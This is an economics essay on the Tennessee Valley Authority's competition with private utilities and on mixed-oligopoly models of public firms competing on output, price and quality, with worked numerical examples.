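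Late in 1938, Willkie told a congressional committee that he valued Tennessee Electric Power, his main company in the state, at $120 million, and that the TVA was offering $65 million. He said the government was in effect telling him, "Sell at our price or we duplicate." He had a fair complaint about the procedure. By his account, Ickes alone judged whether a company's asking price was reasonable, and he also controlled the money for duplicate lines. Willkie said he would accept any disinterested third party as a judge, but that Lilienthal had vetoed a proposal for arbitration.

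The company sold in 1939 for $78.6 million, about a quarter of the way from the TVA's offer to Willkie's valuation. His court campaign had still paid off. Neuburger mentions that the campaign became known as the "thirty million dollar yell", because the delay supposedly let Commonwealth and Southern sell for twice the price first negotiated. The TVA took the power stations and main transmission lines. Eleven cooperatives and twenty-four towns and cities, including Nashville and Chattanooga, took the local networks, and the TVA offered credit to any that could not afford to buy. Time reported that Lilienthal told Roosevelt there would be no more big private utilities in the Tennessee Valley.

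In the valley, the threat of public competition ended in the takeover of Tennessee Electric Power, so nobody can know how far the company would have cut its rates to stay in business. To find out whether the threat held down private rates, economists have to look at the companies that stayed private.

### What happened to prices and growth

Emmons (1997), in *Implications Of Ownership, Regulation, And Market Structure For Performance*, studied utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930, before the New Deal, and in 1942. Comparing cities is hard because price and use affect each other, as Lilienthal had counted on when he set the TVA's rates. Emmons therefore estimated supply and demand together, using differences among cities in who owned the utilities, how the state regulated them and whether they had competitors. He found that regulation, public ownership and competition each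 helped lower prices.

A much larger study found smaller price differences. Kitchens and Jaworski (2017), in *Ownership and the price of residential electricity*, collected data on more than 15,000 markets, which used nearly all the electricity generated for American homes. They compared what public and private suppliers charged for typical amounts of monthly use. The difference was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940.

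Kitchens and Jaworski explain this by what they call a market for ownership. It resembles the stock market, where the managers of a badly run company risk being replaced by a buyer. A private utility that overcharged risked complaints from voters and then a public takeover. Public utilities faced pressure too, since officials who let rates rise could lose the next election, and private companies were expanding. If both pressures were strong, neither kind of supplier could charge much more than the other.

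The two studies are compatible. The 1930 census counted fewer than 200 cities of 50,000 or more, so nearly all of the 15,000 markets were smaller. A large city could support its own efficient plant, while a village with a small municipal plant may have had no cost advantage over a nearby private company. Kitchens and Jaworski also note that earlier research had found lower public prices in large urban markets. But if public ownership lowered prices mainly in big cities, the TVA's example was less useful to the small towns it was meant to help.

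Wholesale prices seem to give stronger evidence for the threat. In 1950 the President's Water Resources Policy Commission (1950), in *A Water Policy for the American People*, compared what private companies charged rural cooperatives for bulk power in different regions. The TVA influenced the market in the Southeast, as South Carolina's state power authority did to a lesser extent, and a federal agency sold power from dams in the Southwest. The commission paired each region with one where no public supplier had a comparable influence. The prices for the year to June 1949, in cents per kWh, were:

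| Region | States | Lowest and highest state | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast | Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi, South Carolina | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Northeast | Maine, New Hampshire, New York, Pennsylvania, Vermont | 1.12 to 1.44 | 1.32 |
| Southwest | Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Midwest | Illinois, Iowa, Kansas, Minnesota, Missouri, Wisconsin | 0.93 to 1.44 | 1.13 |

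These are prices charged by private companies, so the public suppliers' tax and interest advantages do not directly lower them. The gap is also large and appears in both pairs of regions. A cooperative that could instead buy from a federal agency had bargaining power, so a private company that wanted its business had to offer a similar price.

The comparison still has serious faults. It covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the Southeast was already cheaper before the TVA. Power stations in Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas had cheap local natural gas, and wages were lower in the South than in the Northeast. The commission pointed out that both the Southeast and the Northeast had water power, but that deals with only one difference in cost. The commission was also hardly neutral, since its chairman, Morris Cooke, was a leading advocate of federal power and had been the first head of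 the Rural Electrification Administration, the New Deal agency that lent money to farmers' cooperatives. Public competition probably explains some of the gap, but the table cannot show how much.

The TVA's supporters expected its cheap power to help the region grow as well as lower bills. Kitchens (2014), in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*, tested whether it did. His data followed counties from 1929 to 1955, so changes in counties with the TVA could be compared with changes elsewhere. He found that the TVA had little impact on economic growth in the South, and he attributed this to the agency's history and the contracts it signed to expand its territory.

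His result counts against the claim that cheap federal power transformed the valley, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about private companies. If private companies across the South had cut their rates for fear of the TVA, counties outside its area would also have got cheaper power. The TVA could then have helped counties both inside and outside its area, and a comparison between them would show little difference. The TVA believed that something like this had happened, and Kitchens opens his article with its 1965 claim that low rates spread outward like ripples from a pebble dropped in a pond.

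### Would prices have converged anyway?

The negligible price gap that Kitchens and Jaworski found in 1940 could mean that private companies feared losing their towns, or that ownership had never mattered much. Public and private utilities bought similar generators and burned similar coal, so they could have charged similar prices without any threat.

Britain had no TVA, and its public and private suppliers also charged nearly the same prices. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1937), the Minister of Transport gave average prices per unit for 1935–36 of 1.116 pence from public undertakings and 1.142 pence from companies. In the other years he listed, going back to 1925–26, the companies were sometimes slightly cheaper. These figures are weak evidence that ownership makes no difference, because an 1888 Act let British councils buy out a private supplier after 42 years, so by the 1930s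 the oldest companies also faced a takeover threat. The averages also include sales to factories and trams, so a supplier with more industrial customers would have a lower average price even if it charged households the same.

Buyouts can also close the gap between private and public prices, without any private company cutting its price. Suppose ten towns have private suppliers, five charging 6 cents per kWh and five charging 4. Public systems elsewhere charge 4 cents, so the average private price is 1 cent higher. If the five expensive towns buy out their suppliers and charge 4 cents, their customers pay less and the gap falls to zero. Tennessee Electric Power's customers moved from private to public supply in this way between 1935 and 1940.

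Testing whether the threat from the TVA lowered private electricity prices requires comparing places where the threat was strong with places where it was weak. People at the time thought the TVA could sell power within 200 to 300 miles of its dams. If the threat held prices down, private companies within that distance should have cut their rates more than similar companies farther away. Suppose the nearby companies went from 5 cents to 3.5 between 1930 and 1940, while the distant ones went from 5 to 4.2. The distant companies' cut of 0.8 cents would be the general trend, and the threat could account for the other 0.7. If both groups had fallen to 3.5 cents, nearness to the TVA would have made no difference.

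A second comparison would use states where towns had no legal right to own a utility, so PWA grants posed no threat to private companies. If public and private prices were just as close in those states, or in the 1920s before any federal money was available, the threat would look unimportant. Kitchens and Jaworski's data start in 1935, two years after the TVA published its rates, so they provide no earlier baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1939) price indexes for 51 cities could provide one, at least for large cities. They run from March 1923 to December 1938, which gives ten years before the TVA and five after.

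Even with a good baseline, it would be hard to rule out other changes in the 1930s as causes of lower prices. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 put holding companies under federal regulation, including the fees they charged their subsidiaries. A private company could have cut its rates because its parent was charging it less. The law took effect during the five years when Kitchens and Jaworski saw the price gap disappear, and it also applied to companies that the TVA had never threatened.

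The Depression made fuel, labour and borrowing cheaper for both public and private utilities, but it also left towns short of tax revenue. A town that owned its electric system could keep rates up to pay for schools or streets. That would narrow the gap between public and private prices by raising public prices, rather than by lowering private ones as Roosevelt intended.

Appliances cause a different problem. Refrigerators became cheaper and more common, and families who bought them used more electricity. On the TVA's 1933 schedule, a household that went from 50 to 200 kWh a month would see its average price fall from 3 cents to 2.25 cents per kWh, even though the TVA had not changed its rates. Kitchens and Jaworski avoid this by comparing prices at typical levels of use. But heavier use also made each kWh cheaper to supply, so companies might have lowered their rates even without the TVA.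 The TVA's own promotion of appliances also caused some of the growth in demand near its territory.

Even if a careful study found that companies near the TVA cut their rates more than others, it would have measured the effect of a threat backed by a 45 percent grant, cheap loans and power from an agency that paid no federal income tax. A public firm without those subsidies might not have led private companies to cut their rates. Private customers would still have benefited, but a fair account would set that benefit against the cost to taxpayers, and none of these studies does so.

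On this evidence, the threat of public ownership probably held down private prices in some places, especially where a cooperative or town could switch to federal power quickly. The studies do not show how large the effect was or how much of it came from the TVA.

### From challenger to monopoly

The TVA kept growing after the war. From 1949 Congress paid for nine new coal-fired power stations, and private companies on the TVA's borders feared that it would move into their territory. Congress settled the dispute in 1959. It stopped appropriating money for the TVA's power business and let the TVA sell up to $750 million of bonds instead. In return, the TVA could no longer supply power outside the area where it had been the main supplier on 1 July 1957, a boundary known as the fence. The private utilities were pleased. According to a historian whom Neuburger quotes, President Eisenhower told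 the TVA's board that the utilities' presidents were phoning him at night and would give him a golf course in Georgia if he signed.

The fence ended the threat of entry, but companies outside it were still compared with the TVA on price. In the 1990s Congress debated whether to stop paying for the TVA's other work, such as river management, and leave electricity customers to cover it. Neuburger writes that private utilities in the Southeast supported the change because it would raise the TVA's rates and so take some pressure off their own.

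Inside the fence, the TVA was now the only supplier. Its first contracts with distributors, signed in the 1930s, ran for twenty years and required them to buy all their power from the TVA and resell it at prices the TVA set. These terms had a practical justification when the agency was new and needed customers for its dams. Later contracts let a distributor leave on four years' notice after the first ten years, which gave towns some of the bargaining power over the TVA that they had once had over Willkie.

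In 1966 the TVA began a programme that grew to seventeen nuclear reactors, expecting demand to keep doubling. Demand slowed in the 1970s, building costs rose far above the estimates, and the agency abandoned most of the reactors after spending heavily on them. Its debt peaked at $27.4 billion in 1997. It raised rates by 23 percent in 1970, by 9 percent in 1972 and at least seven more times in the 1980s. Coal and interest costs explain some of these increases, and private utilities faced those costs too. But a private utility would normally have had to justify its increases to a state commission, while the TVA's board sets its own rates.

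The TVA also had good reason to fear losing customers. It can raise money only by borrowing, and the fence prevents it from replacing a town that leaves. From 1989 it offered distributors credits to attract industry if they accepted ten years' notice instead of four. In 2019 it offered 3.1 percent off the wholesale price, excluding fuel, to distributors signing a twenty-year contract that renews every year and requires twenty years' notice to leave. A distributor that gives notice loses the discount in stages over ten years but must still buy from the TVA for the full twenty. By November 2022, 147 of the TVA's 153 distributors had signed.

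Leaving is also difficult because the TVA will not carry other suppliers' power over its lines to a customer inside the fence. In 1992 Congress barred federal regulators from ordering it to. A 2005 law seemed to reopen the question, and in 2021 four distributors asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to use it, but they lost. A town that wants another supplier therefore has to build its own line out to the fence. The TVA faced the same problem in the 1930s, when it had to sell Wilson Dam's power to a private company that owned the only lines in the area.

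Wes Kelley, who ran the utility in Huntsville, Alabama, warned his board that the new contracts would remove the "healthy tension" that came with renewals. He said a dissatisfied distributor that could not leave would have to ask Congress to take away the TVA's powers or assets. He also pointed out that distributors would share the TVA's long-term costs without owning any of it or having a say in how it was run. Huntsville signed in 2020, after it and two other cities won some changes.

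Memphis was in a stronger position. Its utility provides about 9 percent of the TVA's revenue and is close enough to the edge of the TVA's territory that building lines to other suppliers might be feasible. It began studying whether to buy from the wholesale market in the central United States, where many generators compete, which gave it an outside price to compare with the TVA's. The utility's managers recommended staying with the TVA and signing the twenty-year contract. In December 2022 the board rejected that contract and kept the existing one, which Memphis can leave on five years' notice.

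## Competing on output and price: the economics of mixed oligopoly

After the TVA bought out its main private rival, customers in its territory could no longer gain from competition between public and private power. In many other industries, such as postal services, banking, airlines and hospitals, some governments have owned one firm for decades and left its competitors in private hands. Merrill and Schneider (1966) began the formal study of these mixed oligopolies in *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries*. They treated running a public firm in a private industry as a fourth choice for governments, besides owning the whole industry, regulating it or leaving it alone.

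Capuano and De Feo (2006), in *Mixed duopoly, privatization and the shadow cost of public funds*, summarise an argument in which a few private firms with the same constant unit cost and limited capacity act together to keep the price up. When a government firm enters, the price falls and total output rises, yet every firm still makes a profit. These conditions favour the public firm because the private firms behave like a cartel, and it could bring less benefit where they already compete.

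### A public firm among profit-seeking rivals

De Fraja and Delbono modelled that case in 1989, and Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, calls their model canonical. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level that sells the total output. Firms in real markets usually set prices, but De Donder (2005), in *L'entreprise publique en concurrence*, explains why most models use quantities. If firms with identical products competed only on price, they would undercut each other until the price reached cost, leaving a public firm nothing to correct. Choosing a quantity also resembles choosing how large a plant to build and then competing on price.

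Suppose the price is *p = a − Q*, where *Q* is total output, and any firm pays *f + (k/2)q²* to make *q* units. Marginal cost is then *kq*, so each unit costs more than the last, as when an electric company starts its cheapest generator first and its most expensive last. One public firm maximises welfare and *n* private firms maximise profit.

A private firm that sells one more unit receives the price *p* but lowers the price of every unit it already sells by 1. It therefore stops expanding when *p − q = kq*, which gives *q = p/(1+k)*. The public firm ignores the effect on its other units, because a lower price only moves money from firms to buyers. It expands until the last unit costs what a buyer will pay for it, so *p = kq₀* and its output is *q₀ = p/k*. Putting these outputs into the demand equation gives

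*public output = a(1+k) / ((1+k)² + nk)*

*each private output = ak / ((1+k)² + nk)*

If the government instead told its firm to maximise profit, all *n* + 1 firms would produce *a/(2+k+n)* each.

Now let *a* = 100, *k* = 1 and *f* = 0, and count in dollars. The table compares an industry with one public firm to an industry of the same size in which every firm seeks profit:

| Private rivals | Price, all seek profit | Price, one public firm | Welfare, all seek profit | Welfare, one public firm |
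|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $40 | $3,125 | $3,200 |
| 2 | $40 | $33.30 | $3,600 | $3,611 |
| 3 | $33.30 | $28.60 | $3,889 | $3,878 |

With one private rival, the public firm makes 40 units instead of 25 and the price falls from $50 to $40. Buyers gain $550. The rival has to accept the lower price, but it cuts its output from 25 units to 20 rather than expanding as the public firm does. At that level, its last unit costs $20 to make and sells for $40. Its profit falls from about $938 to $600.

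With three private rivals the price still falls, but welfare is $11 lower than without the public firm because production is split unevenly. The public firm makes 28.6 units and each rival 14.3, so the public firm's last unit costs $28.60 and a rival's only $14.30. If the public firm made one unit fewer and a rival one more, the same total output would cost about $14 less. Splitting the total of 71.4 units equally among the four firms would save about $77, while the extra output that the public firm brings to the market is worth only about $65. With one rival, the uneven split wastes $100, but the extra output is worth $175.

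Matsumura and Okamura (2009), in *Competition and Privatization Policy*, explain why adding private rivals weakens the case for a public firm. Each private firm becomes smaller and its marginal cost falls, so moving production to it from the public firm saves more. The public firm's extra output also matters less, since several private firms already hold the price down. The number of rivals at which welfare first becomes higher in an all-private industry depends on how fast marginal cost rises. It would be four if marginal cost rose a tenth as fast as in the example, and twelve if it rose ten times as fast.

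The result is only a modest case for privatisation, though it is often cited as one. With three rivals, the public firm lowers welfare by 0.3 percent and the price by 14 percent. This measure of welfare counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar saved by buyers. A government that gave buyers slightly more weight than profits would keep the public firm.

### When the public firm costs more

That example depends on rising marginal cost. If every firm had the same constant unit cost, the public firm would supply the whole market at a price equal to that cost, and the private firms would produce nothing. De Donder writes that economists avoid this outcome, known as the Cournot paradox, by assuming either rising costs or a less efficient public firm.

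If a public firm pays *c* per unit and its single private rival pays nothing, the public firm's best response is *q₀ = a − c − q₁*, which keeps the price at *c* whatever the rival does. The rival's best response is *q₁ = (a − q₀)/2*. Solving the two equations gives a public output of *a − 2c* and a private output of *c*.

With *a* = 100 and *c* = 10, the public firm sells 80 units, the private firm sells 10, and the price is $10. The public firm breaks even and the private firm earns $100, all of it because the public firm has higher costs. If both firms sought profit instead, the price would be $36.70. If waste raised the public firm's cost to $20 a unit, the price would rise to $20 and the private firm would earn $400. At a cost of $50 a unit, the public firm would sell nothing and the private firm would charge the monopoly price of $50.

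This mechanism improves on the comparisons of the 1930s in one respect, because nobody has to read the public firm's accounts. The firm's costs affect its private rival through the market price, but so do mistakes in its accounts. Suppose the public firm counts its cost as $8 a unit because it pays no tax and borrows cheaply, although the resources it uses are worth $10. The price falls to $8 and the rival's profit to $64. Buyers pay less, but welfare falls by $22, mostly because the public firm has replaced two units that the rival could have made at no cost.

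Whether to sell such a firm depends on how far a new owner would cut its costs. If they stayed at $10, welfare would fall from $4,150 to about $4,061. If the new owner matched the rival's zero cost, welfare would rise to about $4,444, even though both firms would then seek profit and the price would be about $33. If the public firm's cost disadvantage were less than roughly $6, selling it would lower welfare even if the new owner eliminated the gap, because the harm from the higher price would exceed the cost savings.

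The evidence does not settle how large the efficiency gap between public and private firms usually is. Poyago-Theotoky cites one large review that found public firms less efficient and a more recent one that favours public ownership. De Donder points out that public firms often operate in monopolies or markets with few sellers, so it is hard to separate the effect of ownership from that of weak competition. De Fraja argued in 1993 that a public firm could have lower costs. A government that cares about buyers as well as profit gains more from a cost cut than a private owner does, so it may be willing to reward managers more for achieving one.

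### Who moves first

So far all the firms have chosen their output at the same moment. If one of them commits itself first, the others have to adapt, and the outcome changes. For the example with rising costs and one private rival:

| Order of decisions | Public output | Private output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seek profit | 25 | 25 | $50 | $3,125 |
| Both choose together | 40 | 20 | $40 | $3,200 |
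| Public firm first | 35.7 | 21.4 | $42.90 | $3,214 |
| Private firm first | 37.5 | 25 | $37.50 | $3,281 |
| Public firm promises to fill any gap | 33.3 | 33.3 | $33.30 | $3,333 |

A public firm that moves first holds back its output a little, which leaves room for its rivals and spreads production more evenly among the firms. It can never do worse than a privatised firm, because it could always choose the output a private owner would have chosen, and its rivals would respond in the same way. With three private rivals, moving first raises welfare to $3,906, above the all-private industry's $3,889. Having many rivals is therefore no longer a reason to privatise if the public firm can commit to an output.

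Welfare is higher still when the private firm goes first. The private firm knows that for each extra unit it makes, the public firm will make half a unit less. An extra unit therefore lowers the price by 50 cents instead of a dollar, so the private firm has less reason to limit its output.

Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, proposed the arrangement in the last row. The public firm works out the total output at which price equals marginal cost for every firm, here 66.7 units, and announces that it will supply whatever part of it the others don't. The price is then $33.30 however much the private firm produces, so the private firm's best choice is to produce until its own marginal cost reaches $33.30. This gives the best possible outcome with any number of private firms.

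The public firm would need to know a great deal to calculate the right total output. Harris and Wiens answer that it at least knows its own costs, from which it can infer something about the costs of similar firms, while a regulator has to rely on what the companies report. They also describe how the public firm could find the total by trial and error. It announces a total, sees how much it has to produce itself, and raises the total if its marginal cost is below the price. If it announced 60 units, the price would be $40. The private firm would make 40 units and the public firm 20, at a marginal cost of $20, so the public firm would raise the total.

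Harris and Wiens admit that a private firm could exploit this rule. At the correct target of 66.7, it could make only 25 units and leave the public firm to make 41.7 at a marginal cost above the price. The public firm would conclude that its target was too high and cut it, which would raise the price. De Donder adds that the private firm might doubt that a government would keep the promise. If the private firm shut down, the public firm would have to make all 66.7 units, the last at a cost of $66.70, and sell them for $33.30 each.

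In *On Public Inefficiencies in a Mixed Duopoly* (Capuano and De Feo, 2009), the firms choose whether to move early or late. Two private firms always move together, but when one firm is public, one may lead and the other follow, which is better for welfare. This gives the public firm a second advantage that simpler comparisons leave out. In this model, where marginal cost is constant and public money is costly to raise, telling a public firm to maximise profit never raises welfare unless the firm also becomes more efficient, and even a large efficiency gain is sometimes not enough.

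Public firms can also misjudge their rivals. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (Yi and Wei, 2024) models firms that think only a few steps ahead. A one-step firm responds to a careless rival, a two-step firm responds to a one-step firm, and so on. Welfare is highest when the public firm thinks exactly one step further than its private rival. If it thinks several steps further, it overestimates how far its rival is thinking.

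### Covering its costs

Cremer, Marchand and Thisse (1989), in *The public firm as an instrument for regulating an oligopolistic market*, modelled a public firm that had to break even, including its fixed costs, while its private rivals maximised profit.

Suppose the public firm with a unit cost of $10 also has a fixed cost of $350. If taxpayers covered the loss, it would still sell 80 units at $10. If it must break even, it cuts its output to 70 units, and its rival then sells 15. The price rises to $15, enough to cover the public firm's unit cost and put $5 per unit toward its fixed cost. This is still less than half the price buyers would pay if both firms sought profit, but the private firm's profit rises from $100 to $225.

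According to Capuano and De Feo's summary, Cremer and colleagues concluded that taking at least one private firm into public ownership always raises welfare. This claim is stronger than De Fraja and Delbono's, and it depends on Cremer and colleagues' assumption that the extra money behind the public firm's higher unit costs went to its workers, so society didn't lose it. If the money instead pays for unnecessary work, public ownership is less beneficial.

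A government that covers the loss has to raise taxes, which discourage some work and investment. Capuano and De Feo build this cost into the public firm's decisions. If raising one dollar of tax costs society $1.20, the public firm in the example with a unit cost of $10 would cut its output from 80 units to 60, and the price would double to $20. The public firm values its own revenue because each dollar it earns is one the government need not raise in tax. The more each dollar of tax costs society, the more the public firm behaves like a private one.

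New private firms could also enter. *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry* (Bennett and La Manna, 2012) finds that a public firm which produces as much as it can while breaking even makes no difference to total output, total cost or welfare. Suppose each firm has a fixed cost of $150 and the rising marginal cost of the earlier example. Private firms enter until they make no profit, when each produces 10 units and the price is $20. Eight of them supply a market of 80 units. At this price, a public firm can produce up to 30 units and still break even, at a cost of $600. Three private firms leave, which together had produced 30 units for the same $600, so total output and the price stay the same.

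A public firm that maximised welfare would stop at 20 units, where its last unit costs $20. It would spend $350 to replace two private firms that together had spent $400, so society would save $50, but the price would not change. In this kind of market a public firm can lower the price for long only if it drives out all of its private rivals. The assumption of free entry fits many shops and small manufacturers, but it does not fit the electricity business of the 1930s well, because a newcomer needed a franchise and a second set of wires.

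### Part-private firms, foreign rivals and subsidies

A government can also sell part of its firm. Matsumura (1998) assumed that a partly private firm maximises a mixture of welfare and its own profit, and that the government sets the mixture by choosing how many shares to sell. He found that the government should never sell the whole firm, and should keep the whole firm only if there is no private competitor. A fully public firm produces too much compared with its rivals, and a small concern for profit leads it to produce less.

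In the example with rising costs, Matsumura and Okamura's formula for the best weight on profit is *nk/((1+k)² + nk)*, which gives 20 percent with one private rival and 43 percent with three. The resulting outputs are the same as when the public firm moves first, and welfare is $3,214 and $3,906 respectively. Selling shares in effect commits the firm to a smaller output. Poyago-Theotoky notes that a contract rewarding managers partly for profit would do the same without a sale. The percentages aren't advice on how many shares to sell, since private owners with 20 percent of a company may have almost no influence on it or a good deal of it.

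Matsumura and Okamura also distinguish the number of competitors from how hard they compete. When there are more private firms, the government should sell more of the public firm. But if the same private firms compete more aggressively, because their managers want to beat their rivals as well as earn a profit, the government should sell less. Aggressive firms already produce more, so their marginal costs are higher and moving production to them saves less.

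When a private rival is foreign, a government that counts only its own citizens' gains ignores the rival's profit and wants its public firm to take some of it away. If the single rival in the rising-cost example is foreign instead of domestic, the public firm expands from 40 units to 50 and the price falls from $40 to $33.30. The public firm's last unit costs $50, more than the price, but buyers also pay the lower price on the 16.7 units they get from the foreign firm. The foreign firm's profit is about $417, compared with $600 for a domestic rival. Poyago-Theotoky reports that the best share of the public firm to sell is smaller when foreigners own more of the private firms.

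Mark White showed in 1996 that if a government pays every firm the right subsidy per unit, prices, output and welfare are the same whether or not one of the firms is public. With one private rival in the example, the right subsidy is $33.30 a unit. A private firm normally limits its output because selling an extra unit lowers the price of its others, and the subsidy exactly offsets that loss. The firm then produces 33.3 units, as a welfare-maximising public firm would, and welfare reaches its maximum of $3,333.

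This result, called privatisation neutrality, is useful mainly for showing when a public firm is needed. A government that could pay the ideal subsidy would have no reason to own a firm. But the subsidy in the example costs taxpayers about $2,222, and much of it goes to firms that are already profitable. Sepahvand (2002), in *Privatisation in a Regulated Market, Open to Foreign Competition*, assumes that the government can raise such sums without discouraging work or investment. Poyago-Theotoky adds that the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organisation have traditionally disliked output subsidies, and that neutrality fails when the public firm's costs differ from its rivals'.

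Neutrality can also fail when there is a foreign competitor. Sepahvand cites Pal and White's (1998) finding that privatisation then always raises the home country's welfare if the government pays a subsidy and all firms choose output simultaneously. Sepahvand shows that neutrality returns if the public firm moves first and takes account of how the foreign firm will respond. The order of decisions was causing the welfare loss under public ownership, so a government could avoid the loss without selling the firm.

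### Research spending

Economists have applied the same kind of model to quality, pollution and research. Private firms can spend too much or too little on research, depending on how easily others can copy the results.

Private firms may spend too much on research when patents are strong. Suppose one laboratory has an 80 percent chance of making a discovery worth $10 million, and adding a second would raise the chance of discovery to 90 percent. Society's expected gain from the second laboratory is $1 million. But if each laboratory is equally likely to win the patent, the second one's owner expects $4.5 million, most of it taken from the first. A private firm would pay $3 million to enter this race, while a public firm concerned with welfare would not. Poyago-Theotoky describes a 1993 model by Delbono and Denicolò in which the presence of a public firm in such a race leads every firm to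 spend less on research and raises welfare.

If rivals can copy freely, private firms may not do the research. Suppose a new process would save each of two firms $6 million and cost $8 million to develop. Neither would pay for it alone. A public firm would count both firms' savings, $12 million in total, and develop the process, which the private firm would then copy voluntarily to save money. Poyago-Theotoky found this result in a 1998 model. In both cases the public firm corrects a private mistake, but in opposite directions, so a government has to know whether private firms in its industry do too much research or too little.

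Other models give less reassuring results. In a 2006 model, a public research institute competes with a private firm and chooses innovations that are too small, while research spending is higher than is best for society. In a 1994 model, the public firm cares only about output and breaking even, and its private rival responds by investing more in cutting costs and becomes more efficient. In a 2015 model, the public firm is the more efficient one when a lot of knowledge leaks between the firms.

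### Does the public firm really maximise welfare?

Nearly all of these models assume that the public firm tries to maximise welfare and knows enough to do so. De Donder points out that, under this assumption, if public firms are as efficient as private ones, the best policy is to nationalise the whole industry, because the government can then tell each plant exactly how much to make. In the four-firm example, this would raise welfare to $4,000, more than any mixture of public and private firms that choose outputs simultaneously. Few economists take that as practical advice, which suggests that the assumption is too generous.

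*Mergers and Acquisitions in Mixed-Oligopoly Markets* (Coloma, 2006) assumes that the public firm's managers like to spend money, because some of it goes to them and because cutting costs is hard work. Their only limit is that the firm can't spend more than it earns, so they choose the output that brings in the most revenue and spend all of it.

Suppose the public firm and one private rival can each make a unit for $10, and the price is again 100 minus total output. A public firm that maximised welfare would supply everyone at $10, and welfare would be $4,050. In Coloma's model the price is $36.70, slightly below the $40 that two private firms would charge. The public firm sells 36.7 units, takes in about $1,344 and spends it all, although it could have made the units for $367. Welfare is about $2,717, which is lower than with two private firms ($3,600) or even a private monopoly (about $3,038).

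Coloma treats all the extra spending as waste. If the whole $978 were instead income to managers, workers and suppliers, welfare would be about $3,694, slightly higher than with two private firms. He acknowledges that his model can't distinguish waste from such income. Either way, changing the public firm's aim moves the price by $26.70 and can move welfare by more than $1,300. In the earlier example with one private rival, changing the order of decisions moved welfare by less than $150. The examples differ in their costs, so this is only a rough comparison, but the public firm's aim seems to matter far more than which firm decides first.

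*Incentives for anticompetitive behavior by public enterprises* finds that a public firm that cares less about profit may have stronger reasons than a private one to price below marginal cost, raise its rivals' costs and keep new competitors out. These tactics usually cost the firm money, which matters less to a manager who mainly wants a larger organisation. A low public price could therefore be a sign that the firm is serving its customers or that it is trying to drive out competitors.

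The TVA has behaved in both ways, first with its low rates in the 1930s and later with its twenty-year contracts. The agency can argue that a town that left would shift its share of the fixed costs onto the remaining customers, but a private monopolist could make the same argument.

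## Competing on quality and safety: when rivals match a higher standard

In models of output competition, firms usually sell identical products, so a public firm influences its rivals through the price. Schools, hospitals and nursing homes also compete on quality, which may matter more to parents and patients than price. A public firm with better service might force private rivals to improve theirs or lose customers. Economists have modelled this kind of competition since the early 1990s, and in their models there are several reasons why a private firm might stay well behind a better public one, or even get worse.

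### Why private firms choose the wrong quality

Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, start from a point the economist Michael Spence made in 1975. An improvement benefits every buyer, but a profit-seeking firm looks mainly at the buyers who are close to leaving, because they limit what it can charge. Suppose a clinic could shorten its waiting times at a cost of $5 per patient. Half of its patients value this at $9, and the other half value it at $3 and would go elsewhere if the fee rose by more than that. The improvement would raise welfare, because it is worth $6 to the average patient and costs $5. But the clinic can't raise its fee by more than $3 without losing half of its patients, so it leaves the waiting times as they are. If the patients close to leaving cared most about waiting, the clinic might spend too much on shortening the waits.

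Two private firms also tend to make their products more different than buyers would like, because firms with similar products compete harder on price. In 1991 Cremer, Marchand and Thisse showed how public ownership could change this. *Notes on “Mixed Oligopoly with Differentiated Products”* (Sun and Cheng, 2007) sets out the calculation. Buyers are spread evenly along a street, and each has a travel cost equal to the square of the distance to a shop. Two private shops open at opposite ends to avoid a price war, although travel costs would be lowest with each shop a quarter of the way in from its end. If one shop is public, it matches its rival's price so that every buyer goes to the nearer shop. The private shop then risks less by moving closer, and both shops end up at the efficient quarter points.

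Laine and Ma point out that competition between shops along a street is mathematically a special case of competition on quality, with each position on the street representing a level of quality. The benefit of a public shop depends on the number of firms. According to Sun and Cheng, having one public shop among three, four or five lowers welfare, and with three, the private shops earn more than they would without the public one.

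Grilo (1994), in *Mixed Duopoly under Vertical Differenciation*, proved a similar result for quality. In the model, two firms use the same production methods, and a better product costs more per unit to make. If one firm seeks profit and the other welfare, the market can reach the best possible outcome. Poyago-Theotoky notes that Grilo does not directly answer whether the public firm will offer the better or the worse product.

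### How far a private firm follows

In Laine and Ma's model, either the public or the private firm can offer the higher quality. Laine and Ma see both patterns in the United States, where the best universities in the Northeast are private, but many public universities in California and other western states are better than the private colleges there. Firms in the model choose quality first, then prices. The public firm sets its price so that the difference between the two firms' prices equals the difference between their costs. If its service costs $3 more per customer than its rival's, it charges $3 more, and only buyers who think the better service is worth the extra money choose it.

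The private firm takes this into account when it chooses its quality. Suppose buyers' valuations of one unit of quality range evenly from $0 to $1, quality *q* costs *q²/2* per customer, and everyone buys from one firm or the other. If the public firm's quality is *q*, Laine and Ma's equations give the private firm's best response as

*(2 + q)/3 if the private firm aims above the public one*

*q/3 if it aims below*

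The private firm earns more by aiming above when the public firm's quality is less than 0.5, and by aiming below when it is more:

| Public quality | Private firm's best response | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Left to themselves, the firms settle at 0.25 and 0.75, with either firm on top, and this is also the efficient outcome.

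In part of this table, the private firm improves when the public firm does. When the public firm raises its quality from 0.75 to 0.90, its price rises with its costs and some of its customers leave. They care more about quality than the private firm's existing customers do, so the private firm improves to suit them. But it improves by only a third as much as the public firm, so the gap between them grows.

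If the public firm raises its quality from 0.40 to 0.60, the private firm cuts its own from 0.80 to 0.20. A high-quality service would no longer differ enough from the public firm's to earn a good profit, so the private firm sells a cheap service to the buyers who care least about quality. The average quality that buyers receive drops from 0.56 to 0.44.

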